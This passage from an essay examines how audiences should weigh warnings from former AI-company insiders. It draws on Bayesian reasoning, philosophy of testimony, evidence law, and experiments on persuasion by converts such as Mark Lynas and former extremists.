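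Suppose the president instead asks a hawk, who likes military operations and opposes only 2 per cent of the sound ones and 40 per cent of the unsound ones. The president learns almost nothing from the hawk's approval. But if the hawk opposes the plan, the probability that it is sound drops to 0.22, and the president should call it off. A president who follows the hawk's advice will choose correctly 89 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent without advice, and the entire gain comes from the rare occasions when the hawk opposes a plan.

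Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy, where leaders answer for their mistakes. Myers argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts the leader to harmful consequences in advance in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

In this account, the value of a warning depends on the listener as well as the speaker. A minister inclined to let AI companies regulate themselves has good reason to listen when a friend of the industry advises against self-regulation, because that advice could change the minister's decision. A campaigner who already supports a ban gains less from the same advice, and would learn more from a fellow campaigner who inspected a company and came back reassured.

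Decision makers can also use surprising advice to persuade others. In *Learning and Signalling* (1997), which builds on Calvert's model, a policy maker consults experts partly for information and partly to convince other people that a policy is worthwhile. Senator Sanders already wanted a pause when he quoted the builders of AI, so their words probably helped him more in persuading others than in making up his own mind.

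The hawk's figures of 2 and 40 per cent also hold only if the hawk does not adjust the advice to get a result. Advisers who care about the decision may adjust it. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may have to stop consulting the aligned adviser to keep the informed one truthful. An adviser's honesty can therefore depend on who else the leader is listening to. A listener who assigns fixed probabilities to a speaker, as in the table, ignores this.

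### A test with newspaper endorsements

In *Media Bias and Influence*, the economists Chiang and Knight (2011) tested whether American voters make the kind of inference Calvert described. Newspapers endorse presidential candidates, and readers usually have some idea which way a newspaper leans. If readers take that lean into account, an endorsement that goes against it should win more votes than one that matches it.

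The reasoning in their working paper, Knight and Chiang (2008), is exact. A newspaper receives an imperfect signal about which candidate is better and endorses the Democrat if the signal passes a certain bar, *p*. A left-leaning newspaper sets a low bar for the Democrat and a right-leaning one sets a high bar. Readers never see the signal, only whether it passed. After a Democratic endorsement, a rational reader's opinion of the Democrat's relative quality should rise in proportion to

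φ(*p*) / (1 − Φ(*p*)),

where φ(*p*) is the height of the bell curve at the bar and Φ(*p*) is the share of the curve below it. Knight and Chiang call this quantity the credibility of the endorsement. It gets larger as the bar gets higher. For a newspaper with a 90 per cent chance of endorsing the Democrat it is about 0.2, and for one with a 35 per cent chance it is about 1.06, so readers should move about five times as far for the second newspaper.

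To test the prediction, the economists used daily surveys of hundreds of voters before the 2000 and 2004 elections. Pollsters reached 12 per cent of the 32,014 people in the sample after their newspaper had made its endorsement, making it possible to compare them with readers of the same newspaper polled before it. The economists estimated each newspaper's leaning from its readers' preferences before the endorsement and from its ownership. The table gives their estimates for five large newspapers in 2000, when the Democrat Al Gore ran against the Republican George W. Bush.

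| Newspaper | Estimated probability of endorsing Gore | Actual endorsement | Estimated share of readers won over |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 90% | Gore | 0.5% |
| Washington Post | 54% | Gore | 2.1% |
| Denver Post | 35% | Gore | 3.1% |
| Chicago Sun-Times | 58% | Bush | 2.7% |
| Dallas Morning News | 17% | Bush | 0.9% |

The economists calculated that the Denver Post's endorsement of Gore won over about six times as large a share of readers as the New York Times's did. They based both shares on a single estimate for all newspapers, since a survey could not measure the movement at each one separately. The evidence that surprising endorsements matter therefore comes from that estimate rather than from this comparison. In the basic analysis, credibility had a statistically significant effect. When the economists treated all endorsements as equally credible, they found a small effect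 that they could not distinguish from zero. When they included both measures, only credibility mattered.

Some of their further checks weakened the result. The effect was clear in 2004 but not in 2000 taken alone, and it was no longer significant when they estimated a newspaper's leaning from everyone in its market instead of from its actual readers. Allowing each newspaper its own trend over time left the effect significant only at the looser 90 per cent level. A left-leaning newspaper might win few converts simply because few of its readers were undecided, but when the economists addressed this objection by looking only at moderate voters, the effect was larger. The study makes it likely that voters do something like the arithmetic above, though newspapers persuade only a few readers in every hundred.

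Newspaper readers know their paper's leaning well because they see its opinions every day and an endorsement every four years. Most people first hear of a departing AI researcher on the day of the resignation, so they have to guess the researcher's leaning from a job title. If the guess is poor, even sensible reasoning from it will lead to an unreliable conclusion.

### Hume and Fricker on checking the witness

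Philosophers have long disagreed about how much a listener should check before believing a speaker. David Hume argued in his 1748 essay *Of Miracles* that we believe people because we have found that their reports usually match the facts, and that we should believe each kind of report as far as it has proved reliable. His grounds for suspicion included witnesses who contradict each other, have a doubtful character, or have "an interest in what they affirm."

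A former insider who speaks against an old employer seems to have no financial interest in doing so. But the absence of a reason for suspicion is weaker evidence than a record of reliability, and a listener following Hume would want to know how often people in this position have been right. Hume also thought people had interests other than money. He wrote that a religious enthusiast may know a story to be false and persist in it with the best intentions, to promote a holy cause, and that vanity can be just as strong a motive.

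Hume would fully trust reports of a miracle only from witnesses whose reputation gave them "a great deal to lose" if they were caught in a falsehood. He also wanted the events to be so public that false witnesses could not avoid being caught. People who praise a former insider's sacrifice often overlook that Hume's penalty falls only on false witnesses, whereas a researcher who gives up a salary loses it whether the warning is true or false. A claim that the company skipped a particular test comes close to meeting Hume's condition if a regulator can inspect the records, but a claim about what machines will do in ten years does not, because nobody can show that it is false until then.

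Hume argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous. Reasoning with likelihood ratios leads to a similar conclusion about claims that are merely improbable. If the listener had begun with a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.3, the loyal employee's warning would have raised it only to 0.09. Well-run companies would then be so common that most warnings would come from them, even though each one rarely produced any. People who think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction can therefore accept that a former insider is sincere and well informed, and reasonably remain unconvinced. They disagree with the insider about the starting probability, and the resignation does little to settle that disagreement.

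In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker agreed with Hume that listeners need grounds for believing what they are told, but she required less of them than he did. She conceded that nobody can confirm from scratch that testimony in general is reliable, because we learned most of what we know from other people. But a listener can often check whether a particular speaker is trustworthy on a particular occasion. Fricker defined a speaker as trustworthy about a statement if the speaker is sincere in making it and competent on the subject, where competence means that the speaker would not sincerely assert the statement unless it were true.

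She thought listeners should assume a speaker is sincere unless they notice signs of insincerity, which they should watch for. They may also assume competence about everyday things, such as what the speaker had for breakfast, so they need not vet every stranger who tells them the time. On subjects where people are often wrong, they have no right to assume competence and need specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

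When a former insider changes sides, the sacrifice is mostly evidence of sincerity, which listeners were already entitled to assume. They still need evidence of competence, because predicting the future of AI is much harder than reporting what one ate for breakfast. Fricker assesses trustworthiness one statement at a time, so the insider's job may provide some of that evidence, but only on the matters the job involved.

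Fricker also thought that a listener's main task is to explain why the speaker made the statement. If a reliable friend reports seeing flying saucers, we ask whether the best explanation is that she has gone mad, was tricked, is joking or really saw them. Kelley and Eagly thought listeners already do something very similar, but Fricker requires the listener to go through the alternative explanations.

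Her advice to monitor the speaker relies on her view that few people lie expertly and that insincerity very often shows in a speaker's manner. *Deception detection research* describes the idea that visible nervousness gives liars away as a folk theory, and cites philosophers who hold it. If the theory is wrong, watching a resignation interview closely is a poor way to judge sincerity, and it is better to ask what the speaker stood to lose if the statement was false.

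### Coady's case for trust by default

The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady criticized Hume's account of testimony in *Testimony: A Philosophical Study* (1992). According to Caraway's (1994) review of the book in *Informal Logic*, Hume justified our trust in testimony by humanity's experience that reports match the facts. Coady objected that each of us knows about other people's experience only because they have told us, so Hume's argument relies on testimony to prove that testimony is reliable. Using only our own experience doesn't repair the argument, because nobody has checked nearly enough witnesses.

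Coady holds that testimony is as basic a source of knowledge as perception, memory and inference. We believe our eyes without first establishing that they work, and we ordinarily believe what people say without first investigating their honesty. He also argues that we could not learn a language without taking many of the reports we hear in it as true. He does not mean that we should believe everything, since one witness can give us a reason to reject another, and our sources of information correct each other.

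On this view, a convert has no more right to be believed than a lifelong critic. A listener needs a positive reason to doubt the critic, and "she always says that" is a weak one, since she may always say it because it has always been true. The listener in the worked example could reply that the calculation doesn't accuse the critic of anything and only measures how much her warning changes the odds. Both positions can be right, because Coady was asking whether we may believe someone, while the likelihood ratio measures how much we learned from hearing them. Someone who knows nothing about AI companies and hears only the critic may be reasonable in believing her.

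Trusting testimony by default is little help when witnesses disagree. If a former insider says that a company's safety work is inadequate and the company says that it is sound, a listener who trusts both has accepted a contradiction. Such conflicts are common because the company nearly always replies to the warning.

### Goldman's advice to a novice

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice with no usable opinion on a subject can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, third-party assessments of them (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

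Novices can seldom judge an expert's arguments directly, because only specialists can check the premises, but they may still notice how the experts perform. Goldman thought that if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, this is some evidence that the first knows more, although a well-coached witness can give the same impression. Even a novice can see that a company has not answered a former insider's specific charge if it replies by saying how seriously it takes safety. The company may have a good answer that confidentiality prevents it from giving, just as confidentiality may have kept the insider from giving the evidence.

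When an insider becomes a critic, the change bears mainly on whether interests have biased their opinion. Goldman thought it common sense to prefer an unbiased expert over one who has a reason to lie, and he added that interests can distort an honest person's opinion too. He cited a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. The gap may partly reflect which drugs each kind of sponsor chose to study. But if company money discourages bad news, an unfavourable report that a company paid for is unusually good evidence against the drug. A former insider's criticism has some of the same force, though less if the speaker has moved to an organisation with interests of its own. Goldman also warned that an entire research community may exaggerate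 its findings to attract funding.

Goldman suggested that track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice cannot judge an expert's prediction when it is made, but can often see later whether it came true, as anyone in Santa Fe on the right day can check an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse there. Audiences seldom notice that this test counts against a convert. Someone who says "I used to think the danger was exaggerated, and I was wrong" has admitted to at least one serious error on the subject of the warning. If the new opinion is correct, a critic who held it all along has the better record. The convert may still deserve more weight on balance, because of what they saw at work or because admitting an error shows some openness to evidence, but the error should be weighed against their judgement.

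Goldman gives less weight to the number of people who agree. If a guru's disciples believe whatever he believes, a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing a disciple. He proved this with likelihood ratios. When two people make the same claim, their combined ratio is the first person's ratio multiplied by a second one. The second ratio is the probability that the other person would agree if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they would agree if it is false, given in each case that the first person has already made the claim. Suppose that a colleague would echo the loyal employee's warning with probability 0.4 whether or not the company's practice is inadequate. The second ratio is then 1, and the listener's probability that the practice is inadequate should stay at 0.81. If the colleague first checks the test records, and would echo the warning with probability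 0.4 if the practice is inadequate but only 0.1 if it isn't, the second ratio is 4 and the listener's probability should rise to about 0.94.

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (not the Coady who wrote *Testimony*) accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea. But he objects that the principle Goldman relied on is not true in general and that the formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman himself allowed that a follower's agreement adds weight if the follower would have noticed a mistake. So when a second person resigns, a listener needs to find out whether that person looked at the evidence separately. Joe Benton decided to leave Anthropic before Jacob Coxon's posts, but the two had worked for the same company, and Goldman thought it extremely common for people in one field to draw their opinions from the same sources.

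### What a court accepts

American courts have a working rule for statements against interest. They generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. The speaker may have lied, misperceived, misremembered or been misunderstood, and the other side cannot cross-examine someone who isn't there. Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3), reprinted in a Lewis & Clark Law School class reading, makes an exception for statements so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them.

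The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) limited this trust. A deputy sheriff stopped Reginald Harris on the highway and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in the boot of his rental car. Harris told a federal agent that he had got it from an unidentified Cuban, that it belonged to a man called Williamson, and that he was to leave it in a particular dumpster. When the agent began to arrange a delivery to trap the buyers, Harris withdrew his claims about the Cuban and the dumpster and said he had been carrying the drugs for Williamson, who was driving ahead in another car. Harris refused to testify at Williamson's trial, but the judge let the agent repeat what Harris had said, and the jury convicted Williamson.

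The Supreme Court set the judgment aside and sent the case back. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the Court, accepted the common-sense basis for the rule, that even people who are not especially honest seldom incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying. But this gives a judge no reason to believe the remarks that surround a confession. O'Connor observed that mixing truth with falsehood is one of the most effective ways to lie, and that a self-damaging truth makes the mixture more persuasive. A court must therefore assess each remark separately.

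In O'Connor's view, Harris had damaged himself by admitting that he knew about the cocaine, because he gave up his only possible defence. He risked little by naming Williamson and perhaps gained something, since minor members of a conspiracy often get shorter sentences if they help to catch the leaders. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, with three colleagues, would have excluded everything Harris told the agent. She reasoned that confessing did him little further harm because the police had already caught him with the cocaine, and that he had confessed while trying to blame someone else. Justice Anthony Kennedy, with two colleagues, read the rule more broadly than O'Connor did, so that it could also cover neutral remarks that accompany a confession.

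Suppose Marta, the invented safety tester, tells a journalist, "I approved a model before my team had finished testing it. My director pushed me into it. The company is going to build something nobody can control." Her first sentence exposes her to blame and perhaps a lawsuit, so a listener can be fairly confident that she believes it. In the second, she shifts part of the blame to someone else, as Harris did. The third adds nothing to the risk she took by speaking to the journalist. She may be right about her director and about the future, but her confession doesn't make either claim more credible. Listeners moved by her frankness will still be tempted to believe all three sentences equally.

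The Court also warned against judging a remark without its context, since an innocent-sounding sentence can be damaging to the speaker. "I hid the gun in Joe's apartment" may not amount to a confession, but it helps the police find the weapon. If Marta says that she met the external testers on Tuesday, the remark seems neutral, but it is damaging if they told her about a dangerous fault that day and she approved the model on Wednesday.

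A judge must decide whether a jury may hear a remark at all, but a listener can give Marta's second and third sentences the weight they would have had from any tester who worked there. That weight may be slight for her forecast, but her account of the director's behaviour is first-hand and deserves to be taken seriously. The rule also concerns only whether a speaker believes what she says, and Marta could sincerely blame herself for skipping tests that her team had in fact completed.

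### When the listener can judge the arguments

Most of these reasons for caring who is speaking apply because the listener cannot judge the matter directly. Caraway notes that logicians usually consider an attack on someone's character a fallacious reply to an argument, which should be judged on its own merits, but a fair reply to testimony, which depends on the witness's competence and honesty. Many former insiders offer both arguments and testimony in the same essay, and readers need to distinguish the two.

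Suppose Marta publishes everything she saw: the test results, the schedule and the emails. A competent listener studies this evidence and judges it twice as probable if the company's practice is inadequate as if it is adequate, which raises the probability of inadequacy from 0.3 to 0.46. The listener then remembers that Marta was a loyal employee, whose warning had a likelihood ratio of 10, and multiplies the odds by 10 as well, which raises the probability to 0.90. This is a mistake because it counts the same evidence twice. The ratio of 10 was high because a loyal employee would probably speak out only after seeing something alarming, and the listener has now seen what Marta saw and found it only mildly alarming.

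Goldman's calculation about disciples shows why. Once a listener has the evidence that persuaded Marta, her conversion adds support only if, *given that evidence*, she would be more likely to change her mind if the claim were true than if it were false. If she was responding only to the documents, and would have responded the same way in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her conversion adds nothing. The same holds when a researcher leaves an AI company because of published arguments about superintelligence. Someone who has read those arguments and found them weak learns from the resignation that an intelligent person found them strong, which they may already have known.

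Few listeners are in this position. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for novices to settle expert disputes by assessing the issue themselves, since training gives experts a significant advantage. Even a careful reader may misunderstand a technical document, and Marta's reaction provides some check because she knows which results are normal. If a figure that the reader passed over alarmed her, the reader should go back to it. And if confidentiality kept her from publishing part of the evidence, her change of mind is still some evidence about that part. Listeners should therefore ask a former insider whether the published reasons fully explain their change of mind. If so, a listener who has understood those reasons and still disagrees should give the change of mind little further weight.

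## How audiences respond to people who say they changed their minds

In the experiments on unexpected positions, readers had to notice for themselves that the speaker was arguing out of character. A convert tells them this and also admits to having been wrong. Some listeners may admire the honesty, while others may wonder whether the speaker really believed the first opinion or will still hold the second one next year. Researchers have found both rewards and penalties for converts, and which one a speaker gets seems to depend largely on how the audience explains the change.

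Early experiments found that audiences responded well to speakers who had changed their minds. In 1973 the psychologist Donald Dutton published a study of what he called the maverick effect, the credibility a speaker gains by abandoning a career. According to *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, 2019), his audiences trusted speakers who had left a comfortable position for a new one more than speakers who repeated their organisation's line, and the mavericks changed more opinions. These mavericks are probably the nearest laboratory counterpart to a researcher who resigns from an AI company. But they had changed sides, left an organisation and given something up, so the comparison can't show which of these made audiences trust them.

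Levine and Valle (1975), in *The convert as a credible communicator*, studied a convert who had given up drinking rather than a career. Participants received a message against alcohol from either a former alcoholic or a lifelong teetotaller. The former alcoholic spoke in the first or third person, and had once drunk either about as much as the participant now did or far more. The teetotaller's message was identical to the former alcoholic's third-person one. Participants rated the speaker, the message and its persuasiveness more highly in all four former-alcoholic versions than in the teetotaller's. They also preferred the first-person message to the third-person one, and the speaker who had once drunk far more than they did to the one who had drunk about as much.

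Levine and Valle's results may not show that audiences reward people for changing their minds, because a former alcoholic may never have thought that heavy drinking was harmless. Unlike the teetotaller, the former alcoholic had experienced the harm, which would also explain why an extreme past helped. A former insider who describes rushed tests probably gains credibility in the same way, but nobody can speak from experience about superintelligent machines. The results are also ratings, and people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their own views.

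### An environmentalist defends modified crops

Lyons and colleagues measured opinions as well as ratings, and their study used a real convert, the British environmental writer Mark Lynas. He had campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops, whose DNA scientists have altered to add or suppress a trait, but in 2013 he told the Oxford Farming Conference that he had been wrong. In spring 2017 they showed 727 American adults excerpts from a video of this talk. The researchers took his account of his own past as given.

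Each person watched one of three versions. In the one-sided version, Lynas said that GM crops need less insecticide, bring billions of dollars to farmers in developing countries, are wanted enough by farmers there that they pirate them, and are safer and more precise than conventionally bred crops. In the second, he listed the opposite beliefs he used to hold, called them myths, and answered them with the same four points. In the third, he also explained why he changed his mind. He had come to see the movement he helped to lead as hostile to science, which clashed with his reliance on science when he argued about climate change, and this led him to read the research on GM crops.

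The researchers considered two explanations for why a conversion might persuade. The conversion could be a *costly signal*, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would find the sacrifice too great. Lynas had risked his standing among environmentalists, so viewers might trust him more. Or the contrast between his old and new beliefs could make his arguments seem stronger, whatever viewers thought of him.

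After the video, viewers answered five questions about GM food, such as whether they would be comfortable eating it and whether they would support a ban on growing it. They then rated Lynas on qualities such as honesty and expertise, and rated the strength of each of his four arguments. To compare the two explanations, the researchers used mediation analysis, which splits a message's effect into the part that works through another factor they measured and the part that doesn't. The table shows the results for the 597 people in the main analysis, except the second row, which comes from a check on all viewers.

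| | One-sided talk | Conversion mentioned | Conversion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the video | 1 min 30 s | 1 min 23 s | 3 min 15 s |
| Viewers who thought Lynas had changed his mind | 54% | 92% | 91% |
| Change in his credibility (7-point scale) | baseline | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| Change in the strength of his arguments (7-point scale) | baseline | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Effect on opinion through argument strength | baseline | +0.15 | +0.15 |
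| Remaining direct effect on opinion | baseline | −0.06 | −0.02 |

Viewers rated Lynas's arguments 0.28 points stronger when he said he had changed his mind. Each additional point of perceived argument strength was associated with an opinion of GM food that was 0.53 points more favourable, giving an indirect effect of 0.15 (0.28 × 0.53). Viewers did not find Lynas reliably more credible as a convert. The researchers concluded that conversion messages work through strong arguments rather than costly signals.

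An effect of 0.15 is about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's opinions vary. The direct effects were in the opposite direction but not statistically significant. Including them lowers the total effects to about 0.08 when Lynas's conversion was only mentioned and 0.13 when it was explained, so his conversion helped a little at most.

The credibility result is also slightly less clear than the conclusion suggests. The explained conversion had an indirect effect through credibility of about 0.01 (95 per cent interval 0.002 to 0.023). Lyons and colleagues treated this effect as absent, although an effect whose interval excludes zero normally counts as significant. They were right that it hardly matters, since the effect through argument strength was about fifteen times larger, and the credibility interval included zero when they adjusted only for age and political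 party.

### What the conversion itself contributed

The second and third versions differed from the one-sided first version in more than the conversion, because in both Lynas also raised and answered four objections. Lyons and colleagues cite several reviews that found such "refutational two-sided" messages more persuasive than one-sided ones. A lifelong supporter of GM crops could have answered objections too, for example by saying, "People think these crops need more chemicals, but they need less." The researchers didn't test such a speaker, so they can't say whether the old beliefs had to be Lynas's own.

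Benjamin Lyons credited the format in *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's announcement of the findings. He said the two-sided message, "presenting old beliefs and then refuting them", had been more effective than a straightforward argument. If that is the whole explanation, lifelong critics of AI could get the same benefit by stating the case for the technology fairly before answering it.

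The comparison group makes it hard to draw any conclusion about trust. More than half of those who watched the one-sided talk also thought Lynas had changed his mind. The question may have prompted that answer, or viewers may have assumed an environmentalist would once have opposed GM crops. The title page had introduced him as the author of two books on climate change, so viewers probably did not expect even the one-sided talk from him. If the attribution account is right, they may already have trusted him more because he was arguing out of character.

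The versions with a conversion raised the share of viewers who believed Lynas had converted by less than 40 percentage points. If that belief increased trust in him, the experiment would have shown less than four-tenths of the full effect. After allowing for this and the usual margin of error, the results for the explained conversion are compatible with anything from no gain in trust to a gain of nearly a whole point on the seven-point scale. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that audiences don't trust converts more.

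The evidence for the other half of the conclusion, that the arguments persuaded viewers, also has a weakness. Viewers gave their opinions of GM food before they rated the arguments, so those who had warmed to GM food may have rated the arguments generously as a result. Some questions about argument strength also nearly repeat the opinion questions, such as whether an argument "helped me feel confident about GM crops". The researchers randomly assigned which video people watched, but not how strong people found the arguments.

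Lyons and colleagues inferred that viewers had examined the arguments carefully and that their new opinions would therefore last. But viewers can call an argument strong without examining it. The researchers would have needed a version with weak arguments to measure scrutiny, as Petty and colleagues had in their tuition experiment, and a later round of questions to measure durability. If viewers were weighing Lynas's case so carefully, it is also odd that hearing why he had changed his mind made no difference to how strong they found it. The third version, which gave his reasons, was more than twice as long as the second, and those reasons are the most useful part for a listener trying to judge a convert.

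The researchers acknowledged that testing one speaker on one topic limited their findings. Less than a fifth of viewers considered genetic modification a very or extremely important issue, and only 8 per cent said they knew a lot about it. Lyons said the results made him more optimistic about changing minds on issues "that haven't been totally polluted by ideology". The effect was about the same regardless of whether viewers were environmentalists or deferred to scientists, but the study provides little evidence about people with firm opinions on GM food.

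Lynas also moved towards the scientific consensus. The US National Academies had concluded that GM crops are as safe as conventional ones, so viewers who wondered why he changed his mind could easily conclude that he had read the research. Lyons and colleagues warned that audiences might respond differently to someone who moved away from the scientific consensus, or from favouring something to opposing it. AI researchers disagree about how dangerous the technology is, so a former insider can't move towards a consensus as Lynas did. Many have also moved in the opposite direction from him, from building a technology to warning about it.

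### How listeners explain the change

Reich and Tormala (2013) proposed in *When Contradictions Foster Persuasion* that people who contradict themselves can become more persuasive, contrary to the common view. They suggested that a contradiction makes listeners ask why the speaker's opinion changed, and that listeners who conclude the speaker learned something new or thought harder about the matter will take the second opinion more seriously than if the speaker had never held the first.

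*The upside of evaluative inconsistency*, Reich's 2014 dissertation, describes a series of experiments on medical decisions, university policies and real purchases. A speaker who switched opinions could be more persuasive than one who gave the final opinion once, and even than one who gave it repeatedly. The last comparison matters when weighing a former insider against a lifelong critic, because the critic has also said the same thing each time.

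The advantage appeared only when the speaker gave strong arguments for the new opinion, listeners already trusted the speaker, and both opinions came from the same person. When the arguments were weak, listeners thought less of the reasons for the switch, and the advantage disappeared or became a disadvantage. A patient who hears one doctor recommend an operation and another advise against it has heard a disagreement, but if the same doctor gives both opinions a few days apart, the patient will wonder what the doctor learned in between. News reports on AI often quote a company that calls its safety work sound and a former employee who disagrees. Readers who assume the employee shared the company's opinion until recently will see a change of mind where there may only be a disagreement.

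Lyons and colleagues looked for the same mechanism and didn't find it. They asked how likely it was that Lynas had gathered new information, how thoughtful he seemed, and whether other people had manipulated him. Viewers of all three versions gave similar answers. This is weak evidence against Reich and Tormala, because the three questions didn't measure one thing very consistently and more than half of the comparison group also believed Lynas had changed his mind. The effect also requires high trust, and viewers rated Lynas's credibility at only 4.65 out of 7 on average, which may be too low.

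People who say they changed their minds seem to gain the most influence with audiences that already trust them. A researcher whom AI engineers already respect may be better able to sway them after changing sides, while a stranger who makes the same announcement gains little. People who trust nobody in the industry may see the announcement as just another change in the industry's message.

### The penalty for changing position

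Other experiments have found that people think less of someone who changes position. In 1979 Allgeier and colleagues had psychology students read the answers a stranger had given to the same attitude survey on two occasions. When some answers had changed, students judged the stranger weaker, more indecisive, less reliable and a worse leader than when the answers stayed the same. The researchers called this the waffle phenomenon, according to the philosopher Kyle Fritz's review of such studies in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* (2023). The students did not know why the answers had changed, and most of the favourable explanations that Reich and Tormala describe depend on knowing the reason.

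The largest body of evidence comes from Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017), who ran 15 studies with nearly 6,000 participants. In one, a politician supports the death penalty and later opposes it. The politician first gives either a practical reason for supporting it, such as the cost of changing the system, or a moral one, that it is "a matter of justice". In some versions, the politician later says that justice still matters most, but that the state can never be certain it isn't killing an innocent person.

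Participants thought politicians who had begun with a moral reason were more hypocritical for changing than those who had begun with a practical one. Fritz reports this difference in all 15 studies, and it was statistically significant in 11. The politicians who had begun with a moral reason also seemed less effective, but significantly so in only 5 of the 15. Participants still saw them as hypocritical when they kept to the same moral value. Fradera (2018), in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, notes that even people who agreed with the new position usually saw hypocrisy, though slightly less of it.

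Kreps and colleagues compared people who changed their minds after taking a moral stance with people who changed their minds after taking a stance that wasn't moral. Audiences judged the first group more harshly, but the effect was modest. The comparison didn't involve people who kept their position, so it doesn't show that changing sides in itself reduces trust. Kreps said in a University of Utah article that leaders who take a moral stance look "inspiring and persuasive at first" but worse if they later change their minds.

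The likely reason is that people expect moral convictions to be permanent, so when a politician gives one up, they conclude that it was probably never a conviction. A convert benefits from the opposite assumption. Viewers who credit Lynas with courage assume that he really did oppose GM crops and that something strong must have changed his mind. If they thought he had only pretended to oppose them, they would have no reason to think that anything had changed his mind, and they would learn nothing about GM crops from his change of position.

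Wallace, Wegener and Petty, who had earlier distinguished bias from dishonesty as reasons to doubt a speaker, found in 2020 that people were more surprised when a biased speaker switched sides than when a dishonest one did. Listeners expect a biased speaker to keep sincerely favoring one side, but they expect a dishonest speaker to say whatever is useful at the time. This fits the attribution account, in which listeners need an explanation, such as strong evidence, for the biased speaker's switch but not for the dishonest speaker's.

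An audience can penalise a speaker for an old opinion by refusing to believe that it was ever sincere. Suppose Marta, the invented safety tester, and her chief executive both spent years telling people that AI was safe, and now both say it isn't, perhaps after seeing the same test results. A listener who thinks Marta believed what she used to say will want to know what changed her mind. If the same listener always took the chief executive's optimism for salesmanship, the executive's warning may look like a new sales pitch.

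The way converts speak about their old side may matter too. Columbia Business School's *Former Skeptics Can Be Your Best Spokespeople* (2016) reports a warning from social and behavioural scientists that converts who "bash their own group too much" lose credibility and influence. Its example is a member of a political party who rejects the party's candidate. Eric Johnson, a marketing professor at the school, said such people can reconcile the choice with their identity by telling themselves that they are still Republicans and that the candidate is not a real one. He added that such a convert can give other members permission to follow.

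The school named no experiment, so this is expert advice and not a measured effect. The advice is plausible because a furious attack makes a grudge seem a more likely motive and makes the speaker seem less like a member of the group. But it is about persuading the speaker's old group. A Google engineer could easily listen to Hinton, who said in his resignation post that the company had behaved responsibly. Someone who already distrusted Google might have preferred harsher criticism, and might even have taken his courtesy as a sign that he was holding back.

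### A former extremist in the classroom

Since the 2000s, former right-wing extremists have told their life stories in German classrooms to discourage pupils from extremism, on the assumption that pupils will believe them. Walsh and Gansewig (2019), in *A former right-wing extremist in school-based prevention work*, tested one such speaker for Germany's National Centre for Crime Prevention.

The speaker, a man in his forties, said he had spent more than ten years in right-wing extremist groups, some of that time as a leader, before running a criminal rocker club and going to prison for a drug offence. He now gave a seminar of about three hours on extremism, violence and his own past. People outside the project team drew lots to choose which 25 ninth-grade classes in the state of Schleswig-Holstein would hear him and which 25, at other schools, would not.

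The pupils liked and believed him. Of the 490 who filled in a questionnaire straight after the seminar, 90 per cent gave him one of the top two grades, and many praised his authenticity. Only two complained that he wasn't credible, and four in five said they had learned something. Based on these answers alone, the seminar would have seemed a success.

The researchers also questioned both groups of classes about five and a half months later, and could use the answers of 564 pupils. Those who had heard him were no less inclined to right-wing extremist attitudes than those who hadn't, and were not reliably more knowledgeable. Among those who had heard him, 36 per cent said they knew of right-wing extremist organisations, against 32 per cent of the others. Only about a quarter in either group had looked into the subject outside school. Walsh and Gansewig found no sign that the stories had made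 extremism attractive, which had worried people who ran a similar programme in Sweden.

The results on delinquency are less clear. Pupils who had heard the seminar reported fewer offences in the simplest analysis, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for factors such as drinking and friends. The adjusted estimate was still about a quarter fewer offences, so a useful effect remains possible. The researchers also could not match pupils' later answers to their earlier ones, and some pupils from right-wing families may have stayed away because taking part required a parent's consent.

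Walsh and Gansewig did not find the results surprising, since a single seminar rarely changes what teenagers think or do. But in a later article, *Involvement of Former Extremists in German Prevention and Education* (2021), they described the results as contrary to what people in the field had assumed. The trial compared the former extremist only with having no speaker, so it doesn't show whether a historian or a victim of right-wing violence would have done better. It found that an audience can think a convert is authentic and still show no effect half a year later. This matches Wood's experiment, where a surprising speaker affected readers' view of him much more than their view of the subject.

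*Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?* reports an experiment with American Muslims in which researchers attributed messages against ISIS to a defector from the group, an imam or the government. Messages attributed to the defector reduced support the most. Those attributed to the imam had a marginal effect in the same direction, so the gap between the two may be partly due to chance. Those attributed to the government had no detectable effect. The overall effect was small, and the messages often backfired. The researchers concluded that the messages did not work on their intended audience.

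Religious or political extremism is a very different subject from AI, and teenagers in Schleswig-Holstein are a different audience from legislators. But both studies had an advantage over the Lynas experiment because the researchers studied people whom society badly wants to persuade. The little they found suggests that former insiders' standing will mostly help them persuade people who have no strong reason to resist the message.

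### What separates a gain from a loss

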